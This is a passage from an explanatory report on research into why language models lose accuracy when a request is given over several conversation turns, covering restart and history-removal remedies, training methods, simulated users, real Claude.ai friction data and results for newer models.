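The team also added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, warning it that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Code improved from 61.3 to 68.0, but Actions fell from 65.0 to 59.0. This is a weak test of whether early answers cause the drop, because the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o asked a question or waited longer before answering.

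The researchers tried none of these remedies on the six best-known models.

### Starting a new conversation

Laban and colleagues advise users to open a new chat when a conversation goes wrong. Users can first ask the model to collect everything they have said so far into a single request, then paste that into the new chat. The estimate of at least 78 percent supports this advice for GPT-4o. It would be sensible to read the collected request before pasting it, because the model could include its own assumptions, such as Andrew's croissant.

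Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the restart and tested it on five models, including GPT-4.1. Their system watches how uncertain the model is as it writes. For each token, the model gives every possible token *v* a probability *P*(*v*), and the entropy of these probabilities is

*H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*)

Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. The system averages it over the whole reply. If the average rises by more than a set threshold from one turn to the next, the model combines the user's messages so far, but none of its own answers, into one request. A fresh copy of the model answers that request, and the conversation continues from there.

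The results for GPT-4.1 look excellent on four of the five tasks.

| Task | SHARDED | With restarts | CONCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.6 | 81.7 | 88.7 |
| Database | 46.0 | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| Actions | 62.9 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| Data-to-Text | 28.6 | 31.0 | 54.4 |
| Math | 70.7 | 91.7 | 89.7 |

However, the restarts were probably not the only difference in set-up that contributed to the improvement. Khalid and colleagues took the SHARDED and CONCAT scores from the original study and ran only their own system, three times per question. They report that GPT-4.1 restarted about once every 38 shards, or roughly once every six questions. So few restarts could raise the Database score by 50 points only if most of them happened on that task, yet the Code, Actions and Math scores improved as well.

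A smaller experiment with Llama 3.1 8B is more informative because it compared different kinds of restart under the same conditions. On Actions, restarts triggered by entropy raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for restarts every five shards and 4.5 for random restarts. The entropy method also restarted least often. On Database, the entropy method gained 40 points, compared with 26 for the fixed schedule, but restarted more than twice as often. The timing of restarts therefore seems to matter, though each comparison used only 50 questions per task.

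### Removing the model's own replies

A restart gathers the user's messages in one place and deletes the model's replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested the effect of the deletion alone. Using the 103 sharded Math problems, they left the user's messages as they were and replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered. In the problems that went from wrong to right, they often found that the model had been misled by its earlier replies, for example by a detail it had invented several turns before.

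Huang and colleagues also looked for this "context pollution" in 150 real chats, with GPT-5.2 writing the replies. A language model acting as judge found it in 104 of 729 replies, or 14.3 percent. The most common form was sticking to an earlier answer despite a new instruction. The researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length in the 96 cases that made up the three main forms, and the judge no longer found pollution in any of them. This suggests that the content of the old replies, rather than their length, causes the pollution. The result isn't very surprising, though, because an error can hardly carry over from a reply that has been removed.

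Deleting all of a model's earlier replies helps some conversations but harms others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using five models and all six of the original tasks. They took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the change fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail.

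The effect depended heavily on the task. Performance rose 22 points on Actions, where all five models improved, but fell 13 points on Code. Actions probably improved because a model that can't see its earlier function calls has to write out the full set. In Code, the earlier program is often worth building on.

Some failed conversations would have succeeded on a second try without any changes. To check whether this explained the improvement, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations by one of the models, Qwen3-14B, and had it rewrite the last reply both with the history intact and with the history replaced. Replacing the history did better by 36 points, so luck clearly wasn't the whole explanation. The average benefit would be much smaller, because they had selected conversations that had gone badly.

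They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had done clearly worse than FULL, and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the score. About 32 percent of all replacements helped, 58 percent changed nothing and 11 percent did harm. Earlier replacements helped slightly more than later ones, but the correlation was weak, at −0.14. The difference should be much larger if the first guess were the main source of trouble, so serious errors can evidently occur at any point in the conversation.

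All this supports the view that models rely too much on their earlier replies, and *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from recent research. It adds that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. Telling the model "there are no croissants" may therefore work better than only repeating the request.

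### Training models to wait

Ordinary training may encourage early guesses. If a model earns a reward only for a correct answer, it might gain by guessing but never by asking a question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, changed the rewards to address this. In some training conversations the user reveals every shard, and the model earns 1 point for a correct final answer. In others the researchers withhold some shards, and the model earns the point only by declining to answer. Training starts with complete requests, then uses requests split into two shards, then three and so on, advancing each time the model does well enough.

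On sharded requests, their performance measure rose from 62.6 to 75.1 percent, and the rate at which the model rightly declined to answer rose from 33.5 to 73.4 percent. Training worked where the hint in GPT-4o's system prompt had largely failed. Because the researchers changed the behaviour and the scores improved, this is better evidence that early answers cause the drop than the grouping by first attempt. It isn't conclusive, since the model also got a lot of practice at solving problems over several turns. The training also rewards the word "Abstain", which is less useful to a real user than a question about what is missing.

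*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports an even larger improvement without a special reward for waiting. It uses a form of distillation in which a model that gets the task information over several turns learns to imitate the same model given all of it in a single message. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and OLMo families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance, whereas no model in the original study kept more than about two thirds.

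These were small models, and neither team's results include any of the six compared here. But the results suggest that the drop comes from how companies train their models and that even small models can learn to avoid most of it.

### A mismatch of intent

Liu and colleagues disagree. They blame wrong guesses about what the user wants, and they argue that better training alone can't fix this. Their argument splits success into two parts:

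P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here R is the reply, C is the conversation so far, and I is a possible intention of the user. The sum runs over all possible intentions. P(R | I) is the model's ability to carry out a known intention, and P(I | C) is how likely it is to infer that intention from the conversation. They argue that P(R | I) hardly changes in conversation, while P(I | C) falls because users leave things out. They regard the model's guesses as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness.

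The proposed remedy is a second language model, the mediator, placed between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, using rules that another model derived from a few earlier failures. The mediator was tested on the four right-or-wrong tasks, with five runs per request and the shards in a logical order.

| Model | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator |
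|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's average in FULL as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60 percent of the loss in each model. Simpler memory aids helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A summary of the conversation raised its score from 53.6 to 54.7, and a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5. These small gains are evidence against forgetting as the main cause, as were the results of the reminders in the original study.

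The experiment is weaker evidence for a mismatch of intent, because it can't separate two effects of the mediator. The mediator clarifies the request, but it also removes the model's old answers, since one of its example rules is to collect details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies.

The claim that training can't solve the problem is also too strong. On the early turns, the model lacks information that training can't supply, such as how many snowballs Jay needs. But the user has normally revealed everything by the last turn, and the CONCAT scores show that most models can work out the intention when the same pieces come in a single message. The small models that Chen and colleagues trained learned to do nearly as well when the pieces came one at a time.

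## Whether the result holds for real users and newer models

Laban and colleagues call their experiment a "controlled underspecification stress test", not a direct measurement of how models behave with real people. The person who posted the paper on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *Interesting research*, found the losses stark but the method "a little artificial".

### How the simulated conversations differ from real ones

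The simulated user always states its goal in the opening message and then adds facts one at a time until the model has them all. Real people also misunderstand terms, give up in frustration or ask for things nobody can provide. All six tasks are in English and have answers that a program or another model can score. The researchers left out creative writing because methods for grading it are less established, so the results don't show whether models also get lost while helping with a short story.

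Laban and colleagues reply that these simplifications make the conversations easier than real ones, so the measured loss is "most likely an underestimate". Some features of the test support this. The simulated user never changes its mind and rarely leaves anything out, but a real user might forget to mention that the snowballs melt. A model also gets credit for its best answer, even if it later replaces it with a wrong one.

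Other features of the test probably make it harder than a real conversation. A person who wants 60 snowballs and sees the model calculate with 50 would probably object at once. The simulated user had no instruction to correct mistakes and might instead mention that some snowballs melt. The researchers read through conversations and saw it correct the model only occasionally. Corrections can help a lot. GPT-4o recovered about half of its lost performance when a final message said that its earlier answers were wrong and restated the whole request.

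People also often give several facts in one message. The researchers address this with the experiment in which two turns were enough to cause a large drop in performance, but that experiment covered only two models and 31 unusually complex requests.

The loss in comparable real conversations could therefore be larger or smaller than 39 percent. But 39 percent is almost certainly too high for chatbot use as a whole, because many requests are complete from the start. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which Serina Chang and colleagues hired people to put complete questions to a chatbot. The participants passed on everything in 34 percent of cases. If models lost nothing in those cases and 39 percent in the rest, the average loss would be about 26 percent. Including simple requests, which Laban and colleagues excluded because they couldn't split them into three pieces, would lower the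 average further.

### A simulated user trained on real chats

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built a more lifelike simulated user and found that GPT-4o did worse with it. This supports the claim that the original result is an underestimate, but it isn't an independent check because Laban and Neville worked on both studies.

Companies train chatbots to be cooperative and thorough, so chatbots that play users tend to be too clear and too patient. Naous and colleagues instead trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on the users' messages in 343,951 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-4o first summarised what each person wanted, without the details. UserLM-8b then learned to use that summary and the conversation so far to predict the person's next message, or that the person would stop.

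To check how well it had learned, the researchers measured its perplexity on messages that real people had written:

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *x*₁ to *x*_N are the tokens of the messages, and *P* is the probability the model assigned to each one. A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. On a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b reached 7.4, while the best existing model in the comparison reached 20.8.

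UserLM-8b also varied its opening messages about as much as real people do, and it was much better than GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini at ending a conversation at the right point. An AI-text detector rated UserLM-8b's messages 80 percent human on average, compared with 90 percent for real people's messages and close to zero for those of GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in the original study.

The researchers then had three simulated users bring 65 Math and Code tasks to GPT-4o, with ten conversations per task.

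| | GPT-4o-mini as user | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated required information (%) | 31.8 | 9.4 | 54.3 |
| Added demands of its own (%) | 9.5 | 1.1 | 43.8 |
| Range of conversation length (turns) | 3.7–5.7 | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |
| Score of GPT-4o as assistant | 73.2 | 74.6 | 57.4 |

With 650 conversations per simulated user, the drop of about 17 points is too large to be chance. Naous and colleagues give no score for the same tasks in a single message, but in the original study GPT-4o averaged 91 on Math and Code in FULL. If the 65 tasks were about as difficult as those, GPT-4o lost roughly a fifth of its score when the two chatbots simulated the user and 37 percent when UserLM-8b did.

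However, GPT-4o's lower score may be only partly due to getting lost. The three simulated users revealed only 76 to 86 percent of the information in the original tasks on average, so GPT-4o sometimes had to answer without a fact it needed. In the original study, the simulated user went through the whole list of shards unless the model solved the task earlier.

UserLM-8b also complicates the result by adding demands, such as one that the function be named "rabbit". If the grading program looked for the original name, GPT-4o could have failed by following the simulated user's instructions. UserLM-8b is also so small that the researchers had to add rules to limit its noise, and some of its confusing messages may be errors of a weak model rather than typical human behaviour.

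### Friction in real conversations with Claude

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found friction in 49.7 percent of 249,834 real conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026.

The Stanford researchers count anything that slows the user down as friction, including rounds of clarification, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude failed half the time. If Claude asks how many snowballs Jay needs, that could count as friction, even though a model should ask this in Laban's test. Friction often led to a better result, especially in complex work such as debugging software.

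The causes of friction are more relevant to Laban's result than its frequency.

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction (%) |
|---|---|
| An incomplete request that the model then misinterpreted | 42.0 |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 28.5 |
| An incomplete request alone | 18.8 |
| Made-up information from the model | 8.3 |
| A user with hostile intent | 0.6 |

Incomplete requests therefore played a part in 60.8 percent of the conversations with friction, or about 30 percent of all conversations:

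0.608 × 0.497 = 0.302

Laban and colleagues were evidently right to treat underspecified requests as an ordinary part of using a chatbot. Real conversations also tended to be longer than the ones in their study, averaging 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for the highest-stakes tasks.

But real users were much less passive than the simulated one. In about half of the conversations with friction, the user tried to repair the misunderstanding directly, for example by correcting Claude's output or supplying what was missing. The friction was productive in 61.8 percent of these conversations. The figure was 76.8 percent when users corrected a factual error and 81.5 percent when they challenged Claude's reasoning. Rewording the same request tended to work less well.

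These percentages suggest that a test in which the user rarely objects leaves out an important way of recovering from a bad answer. They don't prove that challenging a model works better than rewording a request, because people may be more likely to challenge an answer when they already know what is wrong with it.

Only 0.8 percent of users responded to friction by starting over within the same chat. The data can't show how many opened a new chat, as Laban and colleagues recommend.

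All these figures depend on how accurately Claude labelled the conversations, since the researchers received only totals and never read the conversations. They had developed their categories on WildChat, using ten conversations for each. Claude's labels initially matched their own 56 percent of the time, and they revised the instructions until the match was perfect. Because they used the same ten conversations to revise and test the instructions, the perfect match is weak evidence that Claude labels new conversations accurately. Anthropic (2026), which ran the analysis for the researchers, acknowledges that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

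The study also has no equivalent of FULL. To measure a loss like Laban et al.'s in real use, researchers would have to collect everything a user eventually said, give it to the same model in one message and compare the answers.

### Why translation was unaffected

The table gives the BLEU scores for the translation task, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse in conversation.

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
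|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 38.5 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 43.4 | 42.1 |

Laban and colleagues write that each model's scores are within 10 percent of each other. This is slightly wrong for GPT-4o, whose SHARDED score is 14 percent higher than its FULL score, but the higher SHARDED score strengthens their point that there was no loss.

A request to translate two sentences is complete, so the model doesn't have to guess, whereas the opening message in the other tasks asks for something the model can't yet deliver correctly. Laban and colleagues describe the translation task as multi-turn but not underspecified.

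Later sentences can still matter in translation, for example by clarifying an ambiguous word. The researchers point out that BLEU scores hardly reflect such details. A stricter grader might therefore find some loss.

Laban and colleagues suggest that models are most likely to get lost when they have to write something new, when the request has at least three parts, and when each new part changes the whole solution. Handa and Azad used questions with short factual answers and found an average loss of 17 percent, less than half of the original 39 percent, which fits the first condition. But they used different models, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the smaller loss.

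The original scores fit the last condition less well. In Math, a new fact usually changes the whole answer, while in Summary a model can often add the new findings to its previous text. Yet the mean SHARDED scores of the six best-known models were about 75 percent of their FULL scores on both tasks. Translation shows that having several turns isn't harmful in itself, but one exception isn't enough to predict which other tasks are safe.

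### Newer models on the same test

Laban's team has repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, using all six tasks. The Decoder reports that the performance loss in conversation shrank from 39 to 33 percent, with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 among the newer models that still do worse. Its headline gives the loss as "up to 33%", but the comparison with 39 suggests that 33 is an average, in which case some models lost more.

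The article reports the biggest improvement on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. This is less of a change than it appears, because two models were already in that range in the original study. Measured against CONCAT, the baseline The Decoder describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 14 percent on Code and GPT-4.1 lost 18 percent. The other four of the six best-known models lost between 23 and 39 percent, so there was room for improvement, but only scores for individual models would show how much has changed.

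Liu and colleagues published such scores for two newer models when they tested their mediator. The table compares these models with earlier ones from the same companies on the four right-or-wrong tasks. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, so its scores give some idea of how comparable the studies are.

| Model | Study | FULL | SHARDED | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Laban and colleagues | 94.0 | 63.1 | 33 |
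| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | 92.7 | 48.5 | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Laban and colleagues | 96.0 | 54.3 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Liu and colleagues | 94.7 | 60.8 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Laban and colleagues | 86.8 | 50.4 | 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Liu and colleagues | 86.9 | 53.6 | 38 |

(Averaging GPT-5.2's four task scores instead gives 91.1 in FULL and a loss of 47 percent.)

A newer model from the same company is not necessarily better at this test. GPT-5.2 did much worse in conversation than GPT-4.1. Liu's version of the test is unlikely to be the reason, because GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher on it than on the original. DeepSeek's newer model did better than R1, but about half of its 6.5-point lead could come from Liu's version being easier.

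The newer DeepSeek model was also still inconsistent. Wizwand's *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average*, a benchmark listing whose averages match those in Liu's paper, lists its reliability as 88.7 in FULL and 56.2 in SHARDED. If reliability means 100 minus unreliability, as in the original study, its unreliability rose from about 11 to 44. Liu and colleagues used five runs per request instead of ten, so these values aren't directly comparable with R1's 15 and 51, but the increase is similarly large.

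Chen and colleagues independently reproduced the drop on five small open models before retraining them. Each model lost at least 31 percent on the sharded tasks. Three of the five (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Phi-4) were also in the original study, and the other two were Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The experiment shows that another team can obtain the result, but because the models date from 2024, it doesn't show that the result applies to newer ones.

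Other researchers have reused the sharded tasks in ways that don't measure the size of the drop. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested ways of managing the conversation history with GPT-5-mini, but used the requests the model most often failed with the full history, so the scores are low by design. This selection can also exaggerate the benefit of a new method, because some of the earlier failures were bad luck and wouldn't recur on a second try. The researchers therefore also ran GPT-5.4-mini on all 107 Database requests.

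As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results on this test for the strongest public models (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4). Their predecessors' scores aren't a sound basis for an estimate, because GPT-5.2's and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's results changed in opposite directions compared with their companies' earlier models, and the current models are several releases newer.

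Running the test on newer models should be feasible, since Microsoft has published the code and the original experiment cost about $5,000 for 15 models. However, the sharded requests are also public, and a newer model may have seen them in training. A good score would be more convincing if the researchers also used newly written requests. Laban and colleagues warn that companies withdraw old models, so a direct comparison with the six models from 2025 may no longer be possible.

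### Newer models on similar tests

Other multi-turn tests include newer models, but they measure different skills. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model that can use software tools gets an opening request and then follow-up requests that depend on the conversation so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on the second follow-up. GPT-5.4-mini dropped only 2.1 points, but it started at 57.6 percent, so it still scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8 on the second follow-up.

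For every model in that test, most of the loss came at the first follow-up, and scores then stayed roughly level. This resembles the large drop at two turns in Laban's experiment, but the cause may be different. Each follow-up in *ToolTurns* is a new task, not a missing piece of the first one, and it may be harder. The model that judges the answers also isn't given the tool results from earlier tasks, so it may mark down an answer that correctly reuses them.

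*One Battle After Another* (2025) measures how long a model can keep following a user's instructions as a conversation continues. GPT-5 averaged 14.1 fully successful turns, compared with about 6 for the middle group and 3.9 for Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest of the ten models. Maverick's result is only weak evidence about Scout, a different model in the same family. Even GPT-5 scored only 29 percent on recovering after a mistake. This is consistent with Laban's finding that models rarely recover from a wrong turn, although this test requires keeping track of many instructions rather than working out an incomplete request.

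MultiChallenge, a test by the data company Scale AI, allows comparison between generations of models. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 65.7 percent, and the Gemini family's score nearly doubled from its earliest to its latest generation. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same, at 63.2 and 63.4 percent. Claude improved the least, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been the strongest model when the test came out. Models did worst at editing earlier versions of their own answers, and most of Laban's tasks require the same kind of editing when the user adds a condition. Because MultiChallenge doesn't also give models the same request in a single message, higher scores could reflect better models in general rather than a smaller loss in conversation.
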